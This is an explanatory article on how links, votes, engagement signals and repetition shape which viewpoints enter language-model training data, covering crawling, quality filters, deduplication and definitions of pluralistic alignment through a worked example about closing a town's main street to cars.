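# Popularity bias in language models' training data and the fair aggregation of diverse viewpoints

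## Popularity, prevalence and how a language model is trained

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Most of that text comes from the web, which is a lopsided record of what people think. Some pages attract thousands of links while most attract none, and some comments are voted to the top of a discussion or copied across dozens of sites. Popularity bias is a tilt of a dataset or model towards whatever people most often link to, vote for, share or repeat, beyond what its purpose justifies. It matters most where people disagree, because a model that answers a political question or summarises an argument can leave out views that many people hold.

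The term "popularity bias" comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs and products. Researchers there have never agreed on what it means. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) report in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that some use it for any emphasis on popular items, some for a skew in the data, and some only for cases where a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. They define it by its impact, so the bias exists when a focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms someone with a stake in it. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) applies that definition to language models and uses the user's own taste as the baseline. A listener who mostly plays hits loses nothing when the model suggests hits. A baseline is much harder to set for contested opinions.

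### One thread, three counts

Suppose 100 people argue online about whether their town should close its main street to cars. Sixty want to close it to all cars (view A), twenty-five want to close it with exemptions for disabled drivers and deliveries (view B), and fifteen want to keep it open (view C). Each of these is a viewpoint, meaning a position on a contested question together with the reasons that some group shares for it.

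Some people write more often than others. Suppose each supporter of A posts one comment, each supporter of B posts two, and each supporter of C, who feels outnumbered, posts six. Readers, most of whom never write anything, then give out 1,000 upvotes, and B's comments get 500 of them because one of B's supporters is funny.

| View | People | Comments | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the street | 60 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 400 (40%) |
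| B: close it with exemptions | 25 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 500 (50%) |
| C: leave it open | 15 (15%) | 90 (45%) | 100 (10%) |

A wins on people, C on volume of writing and B on votes.

The "People" column gives prevalence, the share of a population that holds a view. The population needs to be named because these figures describe only the 100 people who cared enough to join a thread, and the town as a whole may split quite differently. View C has low prevalence in the thread, which makes it a minority view there, but it could still be the majority view in the town.

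The comments contribute to exposure, which is how often a name, claim or view occurs in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) use the word in this sense in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They count how often a person, place or product appears in the training text under any of its names, and measure its popularity in the world separately, by visits to Wikipedia pages. The same distinction applies to views, although views are harder to count than names because people can express the same view in many different words. If ten other sites copy the funny comment, the exposure of B rises by ten but its prevalence stays the same.

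Engagement signals, such as upvotes, likes, shares, replies and clicks, are recorded reactions to a text. They measure attention, which has many causes besides agreement. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that controversial material, including misinformation, often draws heavy engagement on social media, and that fake accounts can manufacture engagement.

### From web page to answer

Most developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building the institute's Olmo 3 models, so they are an easy case to follow.

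The work starts with crawling, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, and the team began with 252.6 billion documents. Popularity already affects what is collected. A crawler has more routes to a page that many sites link to, and may never reach a thread on an obscure forum. It also saves a text many times if many sites have copied it.

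The team then filtered the pool with simple rules against spam, adult content, odd lengths, excess symbols and languages other than English, which cut it by 84.6%. Next they applied deduplication, which removes or down-weights repeated text. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left, and removing both these and near-copies reduced the pool from about 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. This removes one kind of popularity, since a column that fifty newspapers reprinted now counts roughly once. Ettinger and colleagues still saw some value in the copies as evidence, citing earlier work in which a high duplicate count was a weak sign of good quality. They planned to remove repetition everywhere and then put it back where they wanted it.

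To choose where, they used a quality filter, a rule or classifier that picks which documents stay in the training text. Theirs scores each document by how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Those examples include ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where users vote on what they read. One schedule, given as an illustration, drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. All three views would vanish together if the page with the street thread landed in the bottom 40%, while the model would train on a well-written column in favour of B seven times if that column landed in the top 5%.

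Pretraining follows, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole corpus, in Olmo 3's case up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Developers measure its errors with a quantity called cross-entropy. Take a question with three possible continuations, A, B and C. Write p for the share of each in the training text and q for the probability that the model gives it. The average error is then

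−(p_A log q_A + p_B log q_B + p_C log q_C),

and this is smallest when each q equals the matching p. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, draw the natural conclusion: if random internet users wrote the text, pretraining pushes the model to reproduce their answers in proportion. They offer this as an approximation, since repeated passes over the data and hints in the surrounding words complicate it.

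The important words are "random internet users". In the street thread, the text shares are 30, 25 and 45%, and a model that matches them has an average error of 1.07 (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the shares of people, 60, 25 and 15%, has an error of 1.35, so training would move it away from the true prevalence and towards the shares of text. The two sets of shares differ because fifteen persistent people wrote 45% of the text, and votes and links played no part.

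A freshly pretrained model can continue text but is not yet good at answering questions. Developers first train it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use preference training to make it favour answers that people or other models rate higher. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3's developers instead used direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of a better and a worse answer, followed by a round of reinforcement learning. Popularity at this stage means popularity among raters. If 60 raters like an answer and 40 dislike it, a single score cannot represent the split. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods fit an average preference and treat the disagreement as noise.

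When someone asks a trained model a question, it may answer from what it learned in training, or a search tool may first fetch documents for it to read. Olmo 3's Instruct models, for instance, learned to call outside functions to look things up. Through retrieval, popularity can affect the answer separately from training. If the tool returns the ten comments with the most upvotes, all ten may argue for A or B, and even a carefully trained model would then have nothing from C's supporters to summarise.

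### Three kinds of faithful answer

Whether any of this counts as bias depends on what the answer is for. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be faithful to a divided group, and each gives a different result for the street thread.

An answer has Overton pluralism if it presents all reasonable viewpoints on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer about the street has this property if it sets out A, B and C. The numbers 60, 25 and 15 don't matter once a view is inside the window. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by counting every viewpoint equally. They also offer a version of their measure that weights each view by its prevalence, for cases with many very rare opinions.

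A model is distributionally pluralistic if its repeated answers match the proportions of views in a population. If people ask such a model the street question 100 times, about 60 answers will support A, about 25 will support B and about 15 will support C. This is useful to a researcher who wants the model to stand in for survey respondents. It is an odd sort of fairness for an ordinary reader, because each answer contains only one view. Someone who asks ten times still has about a one in five chance of never seeing C (0.85 to the tenth power is about 0.2).

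Steerable pluralism concerns requests that name a perspective. If a user asks for the case for leaving the street open, the model should give reasons that C's supporters would recognise as their own, whether they number 15 or 85. A model can look even-handed and still fail badly at this, for example by giving a weak version of C that already includes A's objections.

Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to satisfy every definition of pluralism, and that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. In the thread, a model that always lays out all three views never gives A alone, whereas distributional pluralism requires it to do so 60% of the time. A sensible compromise for a summary is to present every view and state how many people hold it, though this still fails the strict test of distributional pluralism, which applies to repeated answers. Sorensen and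 colleagues suggest a similar approach to avoid false balance, which makes a fringe view look as well supported as a common one.

These targets mean little until someone specifies whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), which uses a similar question about car-free streets with a 50/30/20 split, shows how an average can mislead. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, a model that swaps the two groups' opinions gets both badly wrong but still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. In the town, those groups could be shopkeepers and residents.

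### When popularity is good evidence

Some things are popular because they are good, so the influence of popularity is not always a fault. Klimashevskaia and colleagues say plainly that recommending such things is not unfair in itself. Votes can also be evidence of what is true. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct one. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

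The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, stress that voters who have no contact with each other can still fail to be independent, because they share evidence. If all 60 supporters of A read the same newspaper report on last year's trial closure, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report. Online voters can usually see earlier votes too, which encourages herding. Misleading evidence can also push each voter's chance of being right below one half, and then a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it plausible that larger groups generally do better, but they reject the idea that huge ones become infallible.

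Theoretical models of ranking suggest the same conclusion. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, model a market in which people need some effort to look beyond the popular items. Choosing what is popular helps good items rise to the top when that effort is moderate, but popularity is more likely to get in the way of quality when the effort is very low or very high. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, also find a harmful regime and a benign one, in which users have to make a small effort of their own to tell good items from bad.

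Both models, and the jury theorem, assume that there is a right ranking or a right answer to find. There is a right answer to whether shop takings fell during the trial closure, but there may not be one to whether the town should close the street, because people who agree on every fact about takings and traffic can still weigh quiet streets against convenience differently. On such a question, 60 votes for A show that 60 people want A, but are not evidence that the other 40 are mistaken.

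### Settled questions

The reverse error is to include every belief because somebody holds it. Suppose 15 people in the thread insist that last year's trial closure never happened, when the council's records and residents' photographs show that it did. An answer to "Was there a trial closure?" should not include their claim just because of how many people make it.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Taken literally, the second definition makes a false belief reasonable once enough people share it. Sorensen and colleagues do leave room for further restrictions from above, and such a restriction seems unavoidable for questions of fact.

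Philosophers of education have argued over the same boundary, because teachers must choose which questions to present as open. Michael Hand has defended an "epistemic criterion" since 2008: a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Hand's *Revisited* (2025) defends the criterion against objections raised since then. The case for it is strong, because if disagreement alone were enough, a handful of deniers would make it controversial whether the Holocaust happened. But someone has to judge what reason permits, and some educators would rather prepare students for the disputes they will meet in politics, including the irrational positions.

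How a language model should treat the 15 deniers depends largely on whether the user asked what happened or what people in the thread believe. A summary of the thread that left them out would be inaccurate, so a good one says how many there are and adds that the records show otherwise.

AI companies have written versions of this boundary into their own rules. Anthropic says it has trained its models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for ChatGPT, answers should fairly represent "significant viewpoints from reliable sources", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. That phrase requires both significant support and reliable sourcing, and a view may meet only one of these requirements. Fifteen people in a hundred may well be significant, but if no newspaper or official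 report ever made the case for leaving the street open, a model that follows the rule will have little to cite on their behalf.

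## What votes, likes and links measure

View B got the most upvotes in the street thread because one of its supporters was funny. Nobody could tell that from the totals, which look much like the result of a poll. This matters for language models because developers use votes to select training text and sometimes to label one answer as better than another. Much of the problem arises before developers use the votes, from how people vote and how websites arrange what voters see.

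### Early votes attract more votes

A comment with 500 upvotes may be very good, or it may have been lucky with its first few readers. To tell these apart, researchers have assigned early votes at random. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) did this for five months on an unnamed news discussion site, giving some comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and leaving the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

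The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on the score. Taylor explains in the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias that some people also downvoted the comment while others upvoted it to correct the score, and the two reactions cancelled out.

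An artificial vote could raise a score by bringing in more voters, especially ones inclined to upvote. Both kinds of vote did bring in more voters, but Taylor and his colleagues found little evidence that these voters differed from the others. They concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or stories filed under "fun". A dispute over a town's main street would probably count as politics, so its vote totals would be an unreliable measure of opinion.

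Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later they recorded the score and subtracted their own vote. Among 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. An upvote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. But at least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and the extra upvote did not raise the median score. It mostly helped posts that would have scored highly without it.

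The two teams disagree about downvotes, and a companion experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments sharpened the disagreement. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found that a single downvote lowered comments' average final score by 37.4%, while a single upvote did not significantly raise it.

The most likely reason is the order in which each site displays comments. The site in the 2013 experiment sorted them by recency, so a downvoted comment stayed where it was and readers could correct the vote. Reddit ranks comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one early downvote may push a comment out of sight, where readers can't correct the vote. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and Glenski and Weninger did not record where each comment stood in its thread.

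### Position on the page

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of position. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Each screenshot held ten posts, and participants chose one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that each appeared at every position for somebody, and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants.

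The odds that a participant chose a post were about two thirds higher when it sat at the top of the feed than when the same post sat in the bottom half. Interest in the post's topic raised the odds by 40%. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position changed which posts participants looked at, but they rated posts no better for being higher up.

Chan and colleagues found no detectable effect from showing the vote counts, but this doesn't refute the earlier herding experiments. Their estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from 23% lower odds to 63% higher, and every post on this feed was already popular, so participants may have learned little from the counts. The result still suggests that on a site like Reddit, votes may attract further votes mainly by moving a post up the page.

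A site could avoid the problem by showing posts in random order. Lerman and Hogg (2014) conclude in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* that random order gives the least biased estimate of what people like, while ordering by popularity amplifies small early differences until the ranking barely changes. But most posts are dull, and visitors who see them in random order may not come back.

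### When following the crowd helps

The model of Nematzadeh and colleagues puts this trade-off into numbers. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, which stands for how likely people are to choose it when they can't see how popular it is. People then pick items one at a time. With probability β they go by popularity, and otherwise by quality. When they go by quality, an item's chance is proportional to its quality. When they go by popularity, the item ranked r has a chance proportional to

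1/r^α,

where α is the cost of looking further down the list. With three items and α = 1, the chances are 55, 27 and 18%. With α = 3 they are 86, 11 and 3%, so hardly anyone looks past the first.

If everyone goes by quality (β = 0), the average quality of what people pick is 2/3. If everyone goes by popularity, it falls to 1/2, which is no better than picking at random. To see what happens in between, the researchers simulated 100 million picks among 1,000 items:

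- When α is below 1, popularity only lowers the average. People who go by popularity spread their picks so widely that they add noise.
- When α is about 1, some popularity helps, and the best share is about 30%. Nematzadeh and colleagues had put it at about 40% in an earlier version. People who go by quality still pick some poor items, and a ranking that earlier visitors have built steers others away from them.
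- When α is 3, popularity tends to lower the average again, because the first few lucky items take the top places and keep them.

The researchers also measured how well the final popularity ranking matched the quality ranking. Relying more on popularity always made this match worse, even when it raised the average quality of what people picked. A popularity ranking may therefore help someone find a good article even though it would mislead anyone using it to measure opinion, such as a researcher or a person who asks for a summary of what a town thinks.

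### Who votes

Most readers never vote. Glenski and colleagues roughly estimate that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, though their experiment did not measure this directly. Glenski and Weninger cite an older rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read, 9% edit or vote, and 1% post anything new.

If a random 100 of a thread's 40,000 readers voted, the result would usually land within 10 percentage points of the readers' true split, so a small sample is not a problem in itself. But readers choose whether to vote, and this can skew the result. Suppose the readers of the street thread split 60, 25 and 15% between A, B and C, as its writers did. If 0.15% of A's and B's supporters vote, and 0.8% of C's supporters vote because they are angrier, the overall voting rate is still about 0.25%. C then gets 48% of the votes with 15% of the readers, and A gets only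 36%.

Many votes may also be reactions to a headline. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people voted on 73% of posts without reading the content.

Links come from an even narrower group, since making one usually requires a web page or an account on a site that allows links. Link counts also include critical links, such as one from a blogger attacking the council's closure plan. Search engines that favour pages with many links may then make new pages harder to find, though Nematzadeh and colleagues note evidence that the variety of people's searches reduces this effect.

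### What engagement ranking promotes

An upvote expresses approval, but many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement of any kind. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used ten kinds, including replies and spending two minutes on a tweet. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested which tweets this ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

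The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the comparison set, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Both sets reflect whom the user follows, so the user's choice of accounts alone can't explain these differences.

To test whether users simply like angry tweets, Milli and colleagues asked them whether they wanted to see more tweets of each kind. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, engagement was therefore a poor measure even of what the engaged users wanted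 to see.

Ranking by what users say they want also has a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the user's political opponents dropped out. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this, and bridging, which ranks posts by support across opposed groups, is a more direct remedy. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study covers a single moment.

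Later evidence from X (formerly Twitter) supports this and shows that some signals are worse than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to object. X has reportedly weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The engagement data are thin, at 961 actions from 149 people, and the researchers did not test the explanation causally. Still,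 counting replies as support is likely to overstate support by including some people who object.

### Correcting the votes

Statistical methods can partly correct these distortions. *Counterfactual voting adjustment* estimates how people would have voted on an answer if its position and earlier votes had given it no advantage. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) developed it for the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*.

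They begin by reconstructing the history of each question, so that for every vote they know where the answer stood on the page and what votes it already had. They then fit a model in which the probability of an upvote is

σ(q + λR + νL + κ/(1 + D)).

Here q is the quality of the answer, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights λ, ν and κ come from the data and show how strongly voters respond to earlier votes, length and position.

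If λ and κ are both 1 and length is ignored, the next vote on an average answer (q = 0) has an 80% chance of being an upvote when the answer is at the top of the page with 90% positive votes. The chance falls to 64% when the same answer is in tenth place with evenly split votes. An upvote in tenth place is therefore stronger evidence of quality, and the model gives it more weight.

In the last step, Liu and colleagues keep the text of each answer fixed and average its predicted votes over the range of positions and vote histories that answers typically have. They then re-rank the answers by this average. In one toy example, two answers have three upvotes each, but one was always in first place and the other always in second. The method rates the answer in second place slightly higher, at 0.486 against 0.466.

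Nobody knows the true quality of real answers, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o judge the tone of readers' comments and score helpfulness, then compared their rankings with these two substitute measures. The adjusted ranking came closer to these measures than both raw votes and an older correction in about three quarters of 120 communities. On the politics site, its rank correlation with the helpfulness scores was 0.26, against 0.08 for raw votes (1 would be perfect agreement). That is an improvement but still a weak match, and GPT-4o may share some of the voters' biases because it learned from text that people had already voted on and linked to.

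The method assumes that length is the only feature of an answer that affects both its standing and the next vote, but a comment's humor probably affects both too. It also has no record of people who read an answer and didn't vote. It discards the first vote on each answer as lacking context, so it can't assess an answer with one vote or none, and most Reddit comments never get a vote. It also doesn't correct for who votes. If C's supporters vote five times as often as everyone else, the method treats their extra votes as evidence of quality.

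Reweighting the votes cannot recover views that nobody posted. If the town's delivery drivers were at work while the thread was active and none of them commented, the town would have to ask them for their reasons.

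## How links, votes and repetition select training text

Even a view that someone posts online may never reach a language model. Nobody can read the whole web, so developers choose training text using signals that a computer can easily count. Links largely determine which pages a crawler saves. Votes help determine which of those pages pass a quality filter, and the number of copies of a page can determine how often the model is trained on it.

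### Links and the crawl

Many other language models also trained on text from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied most of Olmo 3's text. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of the archive.

People sometimes call the archive a copy of the internet, a description its staff reject. Each monthly crawl saves three to five billion pages. Their addresses come from a database that held about 25 billion in August 2023, and even the database omits much of the web. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach a site by following links from other sites. The score of a site x is

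H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of link steps that lead from y to x. If no chain of links leads from y to x, then y adds nothing.

Suppose the town with the disputed main street has five websites. The newspaper links to the council and to a cycling blog, and both link back to the newspaper. The traders' association links to the council. A drivers' forum links to the traders' association, and nobody links to the forum.

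| Site | Link steps from the other sites | H |
|---|---|---|
| Council | newspaper 1, traders 1, blog 2, forum 2 | 3.00 |
| Newspaper | council 1, blog 1, traders 2, forum 3 | 2.83 |
| Cycling blog | newspaper 1, council 2, traders 3, forum 4 | 2.08 |
| Traders' association | forum 1 | 1.00 |
| Drivers' forum | none | 0 |

The blog and the traders' association each have one incoming link, but the blog scores twice as high because its link comes from a newspaper that every other site leads to. Even a hostile link counts in full. If the blogger links to the drivers' forum to mock it, the forum's score rises from 0 to 2.08, and the traders' score rises from 1 to 2.08 because the forum links to them.

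Common Crawl gives every page on a domain the same starting score, based on the domain's harmonic centrality. It then raises the scores of pages it has never saved or has not saved for some time, lowers those of recently saved pages, and takes the highest-scoring pages until it fills the month's quota. The domain's score also limits how many of its pages the crawl may take, so no site is copied completely. Harmonic centrality treats all linking sites alike, whereas Google's PageRank, the best-known alternative, gives more weight to links from important pages. The staff prefer harmonic centrality because they find it better at avoiding spam. The director also gave Baack a reasonable defence of favouring well-linked sites at all, saying that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk".

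About half the pages in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one, partly because domains such as Wikipedia always score highly, while domains that few others link to score low and appear in only some crawls. Baack argues that this makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. He infers this from interviews about how the crawl works and does not measure which communities are missing. Some gaps have nothing to do with links. The crawler runs from the United States, so multilingual sites often serve it their English version, and Facebook and the *New York Times* block it from most or all of their pages. If the town's drivers argue in a Facebook group, Common Crawl will miss them however popular the group is.

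### Crawling for training value

Developers often throw away more than 90% of what a crawler collects, which suggests that links are a poor guide to what they want. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, replaced links with a prediction of how useful each page would be for training. Their crawler starts from a set of known pages and repeats a short loop:

1. Save the current pages and list every new page they link to.
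2. Fetch each new page and score it with a quality classifier.
3. Add the new pages to a queue, with the highest scores first.
4. Take the top 10,000 pages from the queue and start again.

The researchers simulated this on a stored collection of 900 million English web pages and compared it with two other crawlers, one that went first to the pages with the most incoming links and one that chose pages at random. Each crawler gathered 20 million pages. The researchers trained a small language model (411 million parameters) on each set and gave it 23 standard tests. For reference, they used a model trained on pages that the classifier ranked in the top 10% of the whole collection.

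The model trained on their crawler's pages reached 95% of the yardstick's score, compared with 78% for the random crawler and 70% for the link-based one. Link counts therefore selected worse training pages than random choice did. When the other two crawlers collected twice as many pages and kept the better half, the random crawler's score rose to 88% and the link-based crawler's to 83%. By extrapolation, the new crawler needed 21% as many pages as the link-based one to reach the same performance, or 48% if the count includes pages it fetched only to score them.

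The link-based crawler counted links to individual pages, so the experiment did not test harmonic centrality. Nobody has shown that the gains hold for large models or on the live web. Yu and colleagues measured skills such as reading comprehension, but not the range of views in the text they collected. Their method still depends on links for discovery, because the crawler never explores the links on a page that stays at the bottom of the queue, and so cannot reach a good page that only such pages link to. The classifier that replaced link counts also learned to recognize good text partly from votes on Reddit.

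### Votes and the quality filter

Reddit votes entered language model training in 2019, when OpenAI built WebText, the training text for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI took this score as a sign that other users had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. Since a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author, two more upvotes were enough. Glenski and colleagues found that many Reddit posts finish with scores about this low. A single vote could therefore often decide whether a page was included.

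WebText could only include pages that somebody had shared on Reddit. EleutherAI, a research group, later removed that limit by training a classifier to find text in Common Crawl similar to pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The classifier scores each page's similarity, and EleutherAI set the cut-off to get a corpus of the size it needed. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely alike and include toxic communities, whose upvotes count as much as anyone's.

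A newer classifier of this kind comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for comparing training datasets. DataComp-LM trained fastText, a small and fast program that classifies text by its words and short phrases, to distinguish 200,000 examples of good text from random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other half were questions from ELI5, the Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer. The classifier then scored web pages, and DataComp-LM kept roughly the top tenth.

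A little arithmetic shows what such a score measures. Suppose the two sets are equally large. Write g for how common a certain kind of text is among the good examples, and w for how common it is among random web pages. The best possible classifier gives that kind of text a score of

g / (g + w).

A style nine times as common among the good examples as on the web scores 0.9, and one a third as common scores 0.25. The score therefore measures how closely a text resembles the good examples, and accuracy and fairness affect it only if they change the wording.

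The filter thus applies one forum's taste to pages that nobody voted on. Suppose the cycling blog has a chatty question-and-answer page about why towns close streets to cars, while the traders' association publishes the minutes of a meeting where its members objected. Only the blog page reads like an ELI5 answer, so the filter may well keep it and drop the minutes. If people on one side of the dispute mostly write explainers and people on the other mostly minutes and letters, filtering by style also changes the balance of views, even though the classifier has no information about anyone's opinion.

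*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and suggests that some texts may have received odd scores because news-style writing is common in web crawls but largely absent from the good examples. If so, the filter is poorly suited to local disputes, since many of the arguments appear in newspapers.

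Reddit's voters probably influence the classifier less than this design suggests. Nobody on Reddit voted on the OpenHermes half. In the ELI5 half, votes only decided which answer was used for each question, and the builders did not use the losing answers as examples of bad text. Because the classifier compares winning answers with random web pages, it mainly learns what distinguishes ELI5 from the rest of the web, such as its friendly tone and its habit of answering a question, and learns less about what distinguishes winning answers from losing ones. Isolating the voters' influence would require training a second classifier on the losing answers and comparing the pages that each one keeps.

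Other developers have reused the classifier widely:

- *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, trained its models on about 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM's filtered web text.
- *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested the same mix of OpenHermes and ELI5 for a new filtering system, alongside a version that used the system's own highest-scoring documents as good examples.
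- *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) used the classifier to choose 55 billion tokens from web pages that contain computer code, which is a long way from simple explanations.

Yu and colleagues' crawler goes further by applying the classifier before anyone has saved the pages. A developer who dislikes a filter can normally return to the archive and write a better one, but if crawlers used the same filter, the archive would lack the rejected pages.

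Combining several sources of good text can dilute the taste of any single forum. *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Salesforce filtered text for its xGen-small models with a group of fastText classifiers, each trained on a different source. Salesforce also increased the share of text that each signal favoured separately and then merged the results, so that no one signal dominated. This should admit more styles of writing, though it still excludes any style that none of the chosen sources contains.

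### Copies as votes

A page can also gain influence by appearing many times. If fifty sites reprint a column in favour of view B, each copy works like a vote for B unless someone removes the duplicates. *Pretraining data curation*, a textbook chapter, cites 2021 measurements by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, who found that near-duplicates made up 13.63% of a large news collection and 3.04% of C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl. One 61-word sentence appeared in C4 more than 60,000 times.

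Full deduplication makes each text count only once. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, explains how the model's developers deduplicated 48.83 billion documents. They first removed exact copies, which left 40.21 billion. To find near-copies, they cut each document into short overlapping snippets. They measured the similarity of two documents as the number of snippets they share divided by the number that appear in either.

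Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the developers used a shortcut called MinHash. It gives each document 128 numerical fingerprints, and the chance that two documents match on any one fingerprint equals their similarity. Two versions of a press release with a similarity of 0.9 will match on about 115 of the 128. The software groups documents that match closely and keeps one from each group, preferring curated sources to Common Crawl and newer versions to older ones.

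Deduplication protects small groups from anyone who floods the web with copies, but it compares wording and ignores how many people wrote the text. In the street thread, the fifteen supporters of view C wrote ninety comments in their own words, and nearly all of these would survive. If sixty residents had each posted the same campaign letter, full deduplication would keep only one copy.

Full deduplication can also make a model worse. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the team that built FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The team compared removing duplicates across the whole dataset with removing them only within separate parts of it, and found that training on the fully deduplicated version could be less efficient. They hypothesized that full deduplication removes a larger share of the good documents. For instance, if each part is a separate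 Common Crawl crawl, deduplicating within parts keeps one copy per crawl of a page that stays online for years, while full deduplication keeps only one copy in total.

### Reading common text less often

A gentler option is to keep everything and make the model read common text less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, first train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. They define a document's commonness p as the average probability (the geometric mean) that this model gives to its tokens. They then sort the documents into groups by commonness and give group k a sampling weight of

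W_k = C · (1/p_k)^T,

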